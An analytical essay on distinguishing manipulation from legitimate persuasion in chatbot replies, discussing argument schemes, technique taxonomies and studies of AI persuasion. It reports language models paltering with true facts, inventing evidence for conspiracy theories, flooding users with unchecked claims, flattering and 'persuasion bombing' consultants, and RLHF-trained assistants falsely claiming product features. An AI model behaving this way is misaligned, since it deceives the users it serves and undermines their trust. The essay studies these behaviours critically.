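If a user learns that a chatbot was paid to recommend a drug, the recommendation is no longer evidence that the drug suits them, because a paid chatbot would recommend it either way. The payment doesn't show that the drug is useless, though. Walton borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock between a rebutter, which gives a reason to think a conclusion false, and an undercutter, which breaks the link between a conclusion and the reason offered for it. The payment is an undercutter. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, and then the observer learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be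 red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

It is less clear who should have to answer the questions. Walton thinks some of them defeat an argument as soon as somebody asks them, while others count only if the questioner brings evidence. Carneades, a computer model of argument that uses his schemes, makes one side responsible for each question. In Walton's example, the critic has to put forward the claim that the expert is untrustworthy. That seems fair between people who can investigate each other, but it would leave the chatbot's user in a weak position, because the company has hidden the evidence of bias.

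A rhetorical label gives much less information than the scheme. "Appeal to authority" indicates that a speaker cited an expert, which is roughly the minor premise, but that is not enough to answer any of the six questions.

### Fear, popularity and character

Walton's book *Scare Tactics* (2000) treats appeals to fear in a similar way. According to Snoeck Henkemans's review, textbook authors generally consider these appeals fallacious, and Walton finds this too simple. Many appeals to fear contain ordinary practical reasoning, which says that we should take a certain action because it would prevent something bad that will otherwise happen. Manolescu's *Evaluating Fear Appeals* (2007) accepts much of this approach but proposes changes to make it work better for complicated material such as political debate.

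The warning "Leave tonight or you could die in the fire" is a good argument if a wildfire is two miles away and the wind is blowing towards the town, but a bad one if firefighters have already put the fire out and the speaker wants to burgle the empty house. The difference is whether leaving would avert a danger. People often have to decide before they can be sure. Cummings, who studied the scientific inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease) in British cattle, argues that some so-called fallacies are useful shortcuts in that kind of uncertainty.

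The strength of an appeal to popularity depends on whether the people who hold the view have independent evidence for it. Suppose a villager tells a visitor, "Nobody here drinks from that well." This is a good reason to avoid the well if several families drank from it and fell ill, but a poor one if everyone is repeating a rumour started by a shopkeeper who sells bottled water. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, that falls to 60 percent.

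An *ad hominem* argument, which attacks a speaker's character, can be reasonable when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. Boudry and colleagues give the example of medical researchers on a drug company's payroll. Readers usually have to trust that the researchers left out no data, so it makes sense to be wary. "She works for the company, so don't rely on what she says" is good advice in that situation, but not if she has only pointed out an arithmetic error that anyone could check.

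Some cases fall in between. When a mother who smokes a pack a day tells her child not to smoke, the child may fairly wonder why she hasn't stopped if the arguments are so strong. The mother can reply that nicotine is addictive. The child would make a clear mistake only by concluding from this that smoking must be safe.

Treating the *ad hominem* label as a sign of manipulation could harm users in the sales case, where a drug company funds the chatbot. The most useful thing to tell the user is that this funding may make the chatbot's advice unreliable. That warning is an *ad hominem* argument, so a filter that blocked such arguments would block it.

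### When an emotion fits its object

An emotion fits its object when the object has the features the emotion responds to, such as danger for fear, one's own wrongdoing for guilt, or kindness for gratitude. The emotion must also be about as strong as those features warrant, so mild concern fits a small risk but terror does not.

An emotion can be useful without fitting the facts. A child terrified of a monster in the canal will stay out of the water, though there is no monster. An emotion can also be well supported by the evidence and still not fit, as when a realistic toy gun frightens someone. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* (2024) counts both unfitting emotions and unsupported ones as defects in a message, alongside false claims.

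A smoker who already knows that smoking causes lung cancer learns nothing new from a warning with a photograph of a diseased lung. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such graphic warnings are manipulative. One explanation is that people can know about a risk without feeling it. Smoking is very dangerous, so a picture that makes a smoker more afraid will usually bring the fear more into proportion with the danger. But a genuine photograph of a very rare vaccine side effect could make parents far more afraid of the vaccine than the risk warrants.

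The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them, also works partly through feeling. Someone who asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" wants the listener to imagine an experience, and may offer no new facts. It is hard to believe that everyone who asks this is a manipulator. The feeling draws attention to the relevant fact that the other person will probably suffer much as the listener would. The Encyclopedia allows that even making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if that person is planning something seriously wrong.

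These cases are a problem for defining manipulation as non-rational influence. If all emotional appeals are non-rational, then the smoking warning and the Golden Rule are manipulative, which is implausible. If some are rational, the definition no longer settles which emotional appeals are manipulative. The Encyclopedia adds that using "manipulation" as a morally neutral term for all emotional influence does not help, because we would still have to explain which manipulation is wrong.

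On the trickery account, an emotional appeal is manipulative when the speaker tries to produce an emotion that does not fit its object. But judging fit requires knowledge of that object. To tell whether a frightening message about a drug is a fair warning, a reader has to find out how dangerous the drug is, and the label "appeal to fear" does not help with that.

### Emotion joined to reasons

Another approach is to look at what accompanies the emotion. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, divide political persuasion into four strategies:

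- rational persuasion, which offers a fair selection of facts and reasons
- non-rational persuasion, which works through emotion, images, authority, the speaker's virtues or mental shortcuts
- rational manipulative persuasion, which uses true statements to convey something false, for example by cherry-picking data
- irrational persuasion, which relies on falsehoods or on fallacies such as false dilemmas and attacks on character.

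In their view, rational persuasion is legitimate even when it includes an emotional appeal. Propaganda combines an emotional or other non-rational appeal with misleading facts, falsehoods or fallacies. It serves the speaker's interests without regard for the audience's interest in having true beliefs. They object to propaganda because it interferes with intellectual autonomy, meaning people's ability to direct their own thinking.

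One of their examples of a legitimate emotional appeal is a French advertisement from 2020. In it, a family ignores physical distancing rules to celebrate an elderly relative's birthday, and days later she is in hospital. The music and images play on viewers' feelings, but they also make a real risk easier to notice. Propagandists use music and images too, so a label for emotional appeals would fit both the advertisement and propaganda. On this account, the legitimacy of an emotional appeal depends on whether the facts presented with it are true and fairly chosen.

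Godber and Origgi are less convincing on authority. They class it as non-rational, so on their view an appeal to authority needs separate reasons to be legitimate. In Walton's scheme, a qualified expert's opinion is itself a reason. "My doctor told me to stop taking the drug" can be a good argument from someone who knows no pharmacology. Godber and Origgi also treat attacks on character as irrational, which fits badly with the case of the researchers on a company's payroll.

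Godber and Origgi admit that the boundary between legitimate persuasion and propaganda is blurred. When President Emmanuel Macron said in 2020 that France was at war with an invisible enemy, people who had not followed the evidence about the virus could have taken this for propaganda. When the climate activist Greta Thunberg told the UN in 2019 that people were dying, a critic could object that she implied too direct a link between climate change and deaths. Godber and Origgi defend both speakers because the evidence justified the alarm. They also observe that people read a message more charitably when they share the speaker's politics, and annotators who label political speeches are likely to do the same.

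McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, argues that people can be given reasons without having them stated. For example, a video could show the horrors of factory farming with almost no narration. It would give viewers strong reasons to think factory farming wrong, and spelling those reasons out would weaken the video. McKenna also distinguishes what the persuader does from how the audience responds. Even if the video counts as non-rational persuasion, viewers who change their minds because of what it shows are responding rationally.

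A default option may give people a reason to act without any explicit message. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, McKenna argues that when an employer automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme, the default works like an unspoken recommendation, which is sensible to follow as long as the employer is not taking advantage of them. By contrast, a picture of a fly in a urinal may improve men's aim, but it gives them no reason to care about the mess.

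*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* replies to a different part of the argument. It defends an older definition by the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross, in which propaganda is a political message with an "epistemic" defect, roughly one that makes it a poor guide to the truth. Godber and Origgi had found this too vague. The paper's revised definition specifies the possible defects and requires that the propagandists know about them or ought to. One of the paper's examples also challenges Godber and Origgi's view that propaganda always has a non-rational element. Tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer in factual, scientific-sounding terms, without appealing to emotion. Godber and Origgi could answer that borrowing the prestige of science is itself a non-rational appeal, as they say about Donald Trump's selective use of Covid statistics.

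*The irrationality of propaganda* (2024) rejects the contrast between rational argument and propaganda. It argues that both try to interfere with what people believe, and that the difference between good and bad propaganda is moral.

### Labels as grounds for suspicion

People who defend labels can accept that some appeals to authority or fear are good arguments. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay *Why Fallacies Don't Exist* suggested treating fallacies as "risk signals" that call for a closer look. On this view, false alarms are tolerable if the flagged appeals are bad arguments often enough.

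There are some reasons to distrust appeals to authority. Walton describes a halo effect, in which people give experts too much credit and feel presumptuous about questioning them, and a clever speaker can exploit this. He also cites Freedman's estimate that about two-thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Moti Mizrahi argues that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance, so it is fallacious to believe something because an expert says so. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the barest form of the argument, "Expert E says that A, therefore A", and ignores the other premises. Mizrahi (2019) later defended his position against Botting's view that appeals to expert opinion are strong.

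Even if Freedman and Mizrahi are right about experts, their figures do not justify treating the label "appeal to authority" as a sign of manipulation, because an expert can be wrong without anyone being manipulated. Freedman's estimate also concerns published research, so it casts at least as much doubt on appeals to evidence, which *SafePersuasion* classes as rational. A defender of the label would need to show that appeals to authority are manipulative more often than other appeals.

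The debate about how common fallacies are relies more on impressions than on figures. Boudry used to ask students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates, and thought that most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. After he published his doubts, the sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to "get out more", and other readers wrote of "abundant evidence" for fallacies. How many fallacies someone finds depends partly on how strictly they define one. Walton's critical questions cannot settle the matter either, because he developed them by studying arguments that had gone wrong, and a collection of failures cannot show how often arguments of that type fail.

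A label could still be useful by prompting readers to ask questions. Someone who saw "appeal to authority" next to a chatbot's reply might ask which experts the chatbot meant and who was paying for the advice. But Boudry found that his students labeled arguments without examining them further.

Evaluative labels such as "false dilemma" are more plausible markers of bad arguments, but someone has to establish the fault first. Godber and Origgi cite Trey Hollingsworth, a US congressman who said early in the pandemic that if Americans had to choose between losing their way of life and losing lives, they should accept the loss of life. Godber and Origgi call this a false dilemma because, they argue, protecting public health and reopening the economy go together. Someone who thought the two aims really conflicted would call it an honest statement of a hard choice. An annotator has to decide who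 is right about epidemics and the economy before applying the label, so the label records the annotator's judgement of the argument and cannot replace it. Annotators with different knowledge or politics may well disagree.

A few errors are easier to identify from the reasoning alone. Boudry accepts the prosecutor's fallacy, a recurring mistake in court cases, as a real fallacy. Suppose a forensic test matches one innocent person in a million, and a prosecutor tells the jury that a defendant who matches therefore has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In a country of 50 million people, about 50 innocent people would match, so with no other evidence the defendant is probably innocent.

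Even this label applies equally to a confused prosecutor and a dishonest one. Godber and Origgi allow for people who commit a fallacy by accident, and call them unreasonable rather than irrational.

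## Manipulating people with facts and reasons

A chatbot can mislead someone using only facts and logic, by offering true reasons that leave the person with a false belief. Technique taxonomies generally treat appeals to facts and logic as legitimate, so a filter built on their labels would let such a reply through. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Many people would accept that distinction, but a reply that misleads with true reasons does both.

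### Misleading with true statements

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) studies paltering, which it defines as actively using truthful statements to create a false belief. This differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means staying silent and letting a false belief stand.

Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) gives a famous example. When an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, he answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true because the relationship had ended, but a listener who missed the present tense would have concluded there had never been one.

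People resent paltering when they find out about it. The psychology writer Alex Fradera describes a negotiation experiment in which a buyer concealed commercial plans and a large budget. When participants learned the truth, they thought as badly of a buyer who had paltered as of one who had lied, and did not want to do business with either.

Selective disclosure is a broader term for choosing which facts to pass on. Everyone does this because no reply can include everything. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by language models, therefore excuse a model that shortens an answer, leaves out irrelevant details, protects private information or openly declines to share something. An omission becomes misleading when the missing fact would change what the listener believes or does.

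Checking the sources may not reveal the problem. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, includes citing real sources selectively and quoting accurately but out of context. A reader who looks up the reference will find that the source exists and the quotation is accurate.

### A scan that finds cancer early

Suppose a healthy 60-year-old asks a chatbot whether to pay for a yearly scan for a certain cancer. The clinic that sells the scan also runs the chatbot, which replies:

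1. "The scan finds this cancer about three years before symptoms appear."
2. "Five years after diagnosis, 80 percent of patients diagnosed by scan are alive, compared with 30 percent of those diagnosed from symptoms."
3. "So patients are much more likely to be alive five years after diagnosis if a scan found their cancer."

All three sentences in this invented case are true. An annotator would label the first two "evidence" and the third "logic", and the logic is sound. The user naturally concludes that having the scan would help them live longer.

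The chatbot has left out a trial in which 10,000 people had yearly scans and 10,000 did not. Over 15 years, 40 people in each group died of the cancer. The scan brings the diagnosis forward but does not delay death. A woman who will die of this cancer at 70 lowers the five-year survival rate if she is diagnosed from symptoms at 67, because she lives only three more years. She raises the rate if a scan finds the cancer at 64, because she then lives six years after diagnosis. Epidemiologists call this effect on survival rates lead-time bias. The scan has not lengthened her life, but it has made her a cancer patient for three years longer.

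The chatbot left out many other facts, such as how long the scan takes and who made the machine. One way to find the omission that matters is to add the missing facts back one at a time. The user would still want the scan after learning that it takes 20 minutes, but the trial result removes the main reason to pay for it, even though it doesn't contradict anything the chatbot said.

An honest chatbot might have replied, "Cancer specialists advise against this scan, and it could lead to an operation you don't need." An annotator could label that reply an appeal to authority and an appeal to fear. A filter based on those labels would flag the honest reply and pass the misleading one. The misleading reply would also score zero in an experiment that counted manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt. A user could have exposed the problem by asking whether anyone had compared death rates, but a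 user who knew to ask that would have had little need for the chatbot's advice.

### Framing and flooding

Framing means choosing how to describe a fact. Sometimes the description hides information. "This drug halves your risk" is true whether the risk falls from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A careful reader can ask for the missing numbers. But Gorin's doctor hid no numbers by quoting the 10 percent death rate instead of the survival rate. Each rate implies the other, so there is nothing in the statement to correct or complete.

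Flooding means making more claims than the listener can check in the time available. In one set of experiments described below, an AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 74 minutes. A listener who checked only a few would probably miss the errors. If four of the 37 were false and the listener checked five at random, they would have a 54 percent chance of missing all four.

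A long list of true claims on one side can also make a listener miss the single fact that matters on the other. But a good teacher makes many claims too, so the number alone doesn't show manipulation.

### How chatbots change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of it. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, giving facts and evidence, or simply trying to be as persuasive as possible.

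Models instructed to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 points for models given the basic instruction. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as moral reframing, did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions.

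The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings largely matched those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the 466,769 claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Under the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate.

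False claims may be more persuasive, but inaccuracy could also be a by-product of making so many claims. Some evidence favours the by-product explanation. Telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

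*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. After some of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, its lead was 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead disappeared.

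Shorter, slower messages differ in more than the number of claims, but other results also suggest that the number mattered. Participants thought that the constrained AI made weaker arguments and taught them less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, so accuracy does not seem to have made the claims persuasive. The results for the debaters fit this explanation less well. After practice, they made 54 percent more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, though the increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation.

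Participants could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In a final experiment, an AI raised money for the charity Save the Children by giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. People who talked to it gave 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional canvassers increased giving by 7 points. Donors also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, although it was instructed to focus on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Still, the ratings suggest that labeling a message "evidence" reveals little about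 how its audience felt.

The researchers had instructed the AI to rely on information, so these experiments do not show that chatbots would use this strategy without being told to. Most of the effect on political opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. A change of opinion is also not proof of manipulation, since many of the arguments may have been good. But the experiments do show that telling some leading models to give facts and evidence, the strategy that labels would treat as most respectable, made them less accurate, and that people talking to an AI are unlikely to notice its errors.

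### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that short conversations with a language model could make people less confident in a conspiracy theory, with effects that lasted for months. The same group later attributed this mainly to facts and evidence.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method would also work in reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories false.

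The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version with almost no safeguards and another used the standard model, and the researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
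|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the models could invent evidence, they were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In these two experiments, participants said they had learned more from the arguments for the theories than from the arguments against them, which they also rated as weaker.

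Instructing the model to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its debunking. It was worse at promoting them partly because in 15 percent of the conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect.

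Costello and colleagues suggest that the truthful model was paltering. It could select suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true claims side by side to imply something false. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by about 11 points in the first two experiments and 5 in the third. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the truthful model still made a few false claims, so paltering is a likely but unproven explanation.

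The fourth experiment tested newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Claude raised belief by 23 points, Grok by 21 and Gemini by 16. The models differ in many other ways, but there is no sign here that more false claims meant more persuasion. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

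Debunkers may use appeals that look suspicious on a list of rhetorical labels. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, the model lowered belief in participants' own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. It also did better than a list of the known facts.

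Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model used less evidence than it did against older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and told people to rely on credible sources. After Kirk's death, it emphasized the harm that conspiracy theories do more heavily. One example Costello and colleagues give of this strategy is "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." An annotator could reasonably label that an appeal to guilt, but would label a model's carefully chosen facts in support of such a theory "evidence".

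### "Persuasion bombing"

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, instead examined what a model did when management consultants were simply trying to check its work. The study involved 244 consultants, all from Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*.

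Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which consultants used GPT-4 to help decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Seventy-two of them tried to validate its answers. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in the replies into Aristotle's ethos, logos and pathos. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept to its original conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mixture of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers called this behaviour "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not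 requested.

The appeals that Stackpole's title blames as rhetorical tricks could also have been part of a good answer. Suppose a consultant misreads a table and challenges a correct recommendation. The model checks its work, adds some figures, sets out the calculation, apologises for having been unclear and stands by its answer. An annotator would find appeals to credibility, logic and emotion in this reply too, yet the consultant would have no reason to complain. The main fault in persuasion bombing is that the model defends its answer whether or not the objection is sound.

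A model can also fail to respond to reasons by giving in too easily. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. A consultant could learn very little by challenging a model that always gives in or never does.

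The appeals in persuasion bombing can still do harm of their own. An apology followed by new calculations suggests that the model has reconsidered. If it has not, the user may think the answer has been checked more carefully than it has. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised and then told the user that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Whether that was a helpful observation or an attempt to shift the blame depends on what the user had provided.

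The study leaves some doubt about how often GPT-4 was wrong to keep defending its answer. The blogger Stephen Downes questions whether the business problem had a correct answer, and points out that the model dates from 2023. If several brands were reasonable investments, GPT-4 was not necessarily making a mistake when it kept defending one of them. A clearer experiment would give the model sound and unsound objections to answers already known to be right or wrong.

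### What fact-checking can and cannot catch

A defender of labels could reply that labels are only meant to flag suspicious appeals, while fact-checkers deal with false or misleading evidence. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that the label "evidence" does not show that an argument is legitimate. But the division of labour makes sense in practice, because fact-checking catches a lot of bad evidence.

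In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI shopping assistants that had information about products, while the customer could see only the price. Some of the assistants had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies people rate highly. Before this training, one model said that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 12 percent of cases where it did not. Afterwards, it did so in 68 percent. The researchers found that the training had weakened the model's commitment to reporting the facts more than its grasp of them. Anyone with the product specifications could expose these false claims.

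Corrections can also undo much of the damage. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, participants had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, they then believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. They had also read a notice that the first AI might have used false information, so distrust of that AI may explain part of the effect.

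Paltering is much harder for a fact-checker to catch. Liang and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends an investment fund by saying it has "historically" had strong returns, without mentioning the high risks. A fact-checker would look up the returns and find the sentence accurate. The three sentences about the cancer scan and the doctor's 10 percent figure would also pass. A fact-checker would not find the drug company's payment to the heart-drug chatbot in any public source.

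A fact-checker could also ask whether the overall impression is true, which can work when the conclusion is factual and somebody knows the answer. A cancer specialist who had read the trial would immediately see what was wrong with the advice about the scan. Someone checking a case for a false conspiracy theory could also start with the conclusion, even if the supporting claims were accurate.

People often use facts to argue for conclusions that no fact can settle, such as "this fund is right for you" or "Britain should build more nuclear power stations". To decide whether such an argument is misleading, a critic has to judge whether the speaker chose the facts fairly. Two honest engineers could choose different facts about nuclear power because they disagree about which risks matter most. A lobbyist could present the same facts as one of the engineers and leave out the rest on purpose.

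## What the technique taxonomies mark

Technique taxonomies define their labels and usually give examples, so anyone can check what the labels pick out without settling what manipulation is. It is enough to check whether the examples fit the definitions and whether different taxonomies classify the same technique the same way.

### Twenty-three techniques for news articles

*Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) sets out a list of 23 techniques in six groups, an earlier version of the list of 25 described above. One aim was to help identify manipulation attempts and deceptive content in the news. About 40 annotators applied the list to 1,612 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian.

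| Group | What the text does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the topic | Casting doubt, questioning the reputation, name calling (or labelling), charges of hypocrisy, guilt by association |
| Justification | Backs a statement with an explanation or appeal | Flag waving; appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice |
| Simplification | Makes a problem look simpler than it is | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma |
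| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

Only the last group has "manipulative" in its name, and even that group includes some innocent techniques. Its example of repetition is a film fan who keeps saying that *The Hurt Locker* deserves an Oscar, which doesn't seem to manipulate anyone.

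The definition of "justification" is neutral, since nearly every argument consists of a statement and support for it. The definition of "appeal to authority" is also neutral. It covers valid and invalid authorities alike, although the tone of a passage must show that it does more than name its source. In the example, a speaker wants to add something to the creed because the Pope said it was true. A Catholic could reply that the Pope is the right person to ask about doctrine. Annotators don't have to decide whether he is a valid authority, so the label doesn't show whether the appeal is a good one.

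"Appeal to time" applies when an argument centres on the idea that the time has come for a particular action. Piskorski and colleagues illustrate it, without naming him, with a passage from Martin Luther King's 1963 "I Have a Dream" speech. King rejects "the tranquilizing drug of gradualism" and calls for racial justice now. He was answering people who had told civil rights campaigners to wait, and he had already given a reason not to, which was that Black Americans still were not free a century after the Emancipation Proclamation.

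King's passage fits the definition and is one of the most admired arguments in American politics, so the label alone doesn't show manipulation. A salesperson who tells a couple that now is the time to buy a timeshare would get the same label. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to know whether there is a good reason to hurry. In the news articles, appeals to time were most characteristic of climate change coverage, where the case for hurrying depends on climate science.

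Some examples fit their definitions less well. "Casting doubt" means questioning someone's credibility instead of offering a proper argument about the topic. The example is a question about whether a man has enough experience and time left to finish a complex task. If the topic is whether to give him the task, this is a proper argument, and a careful manager would raise it.

The annotation rules create a further difficulty for evaluative labels, whose definitions include a fault. Annotators must not use outside knowledge to decide whether a technique is present, or treat the task as fact-checking. Yet the example of a false dilemma is a claim that people must either take Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine or die. Most readers recognise the fault because they know that other vaccines exist and that most unvaccinated people survived. An annotator who followed the rule strictly could go only by the "either...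 or" wording. A surgeon who tells a patient with a ruptured aorta "Either we operate or you die" uses the same wording and is almost certainly right. The rule therefore turns the evaluative label into a descriptive one that marks any choice presented as having two options.

Annotators must also label quotations from the point of view of the person quoted, so a newspaper that quotes a demagogue to expose him can get the same labels as one that supports him. The articles, which came from both mainstream outlets and ones likely to spread misinformation, averaged about 23 labelled passages each. Loaded language and name calling made up 42 percent of all labels.

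The list therefore works better as a description of how journalists and politicians argue than as a test for manipulation. Piskorski and colleagues mostly treat it that way. They use the term "persuasion techniques" and remind annotators that a true claim can contain one. Other researchers have sorted techniques into acceptable and manipulative ones.

### Where the two-way split comes from

The split often comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers mostly from Google DeepMind. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

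Both of their main definitions begin with AI output that is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output has to meet two conditions:

- It exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, meaning mental shortcuts, or it misrepresents information.
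- It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

The condition that decisions be degraded keeps the definition from covering too much. Trusting a doctor is a mental shortcut, but it usually improves a patient's decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that rules of thumb can beat long analysis when people are uncertain. They also accept that emotions have a proper place in rational deliberation. Under their definition, the honest chatbot that says most cardiologists would advise a drug is not manipulating its user, because the shortcut leads to a good decision. The paid chatbot is manipulating its user, because it exploits the same shortcut to produce a bad decision.

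That seems the right result, but to reach it a reader has to know how the reply is likely to affect the user's decision, as well as what it says. Similarly, to apply the definition of rational persuasion, someone has to judge whether the facts are relevant and the reasons sound.

El-Sayed and colleagues warn that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both kinds of persuasion. A fitness coach might explain the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. They add that rational persuasion can also do harm. Someone could be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

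### Ten techniques with a verdict attached

Kong and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that annotators could apply to real comments, and found the existing ones unsuitable. El-Sayed's group had listed specific techniques only for manipulation. Some of these were abstract, such as gaslighting, and others overlapped, such as threats and appeals to negative emotion. Kong's group collected techniques and definitions from earlier studies, removed duplicates and vague entries, and kept ten.

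They class four techniques as rational persuasion:

- empirical evidence, which uses data, statistics and facts
- logical appeal, which supports a claim by reasoning
- personal disclosure, which shares stories, experiences or opinions
- persuasive inquiry, which asks questions that encourage reflection or reasoning.

They class six as manipulation:

- authority appeal, which uses people's tendency to credit an authority's opinion
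- negative emotional appeal, which stirs up guilt, fear, regret or shame
- othering, which sets "us" against "them"
- scarcity, which creates a sense of shortage or urgency
- social conformity, which uses people's tendency to follow the norms of their group
- status quo bias, which uses people's preference for leaving things as they are.

The researchers assigned each technique to one side from earlier research and the technique's own definition, not from studying how the techniques work on people. Negative emotional appeal, othering and social conformity were already on El-Sayed's list of manipulative strategies. Earlier studies had linked the other three to mental shortcuts or biases.

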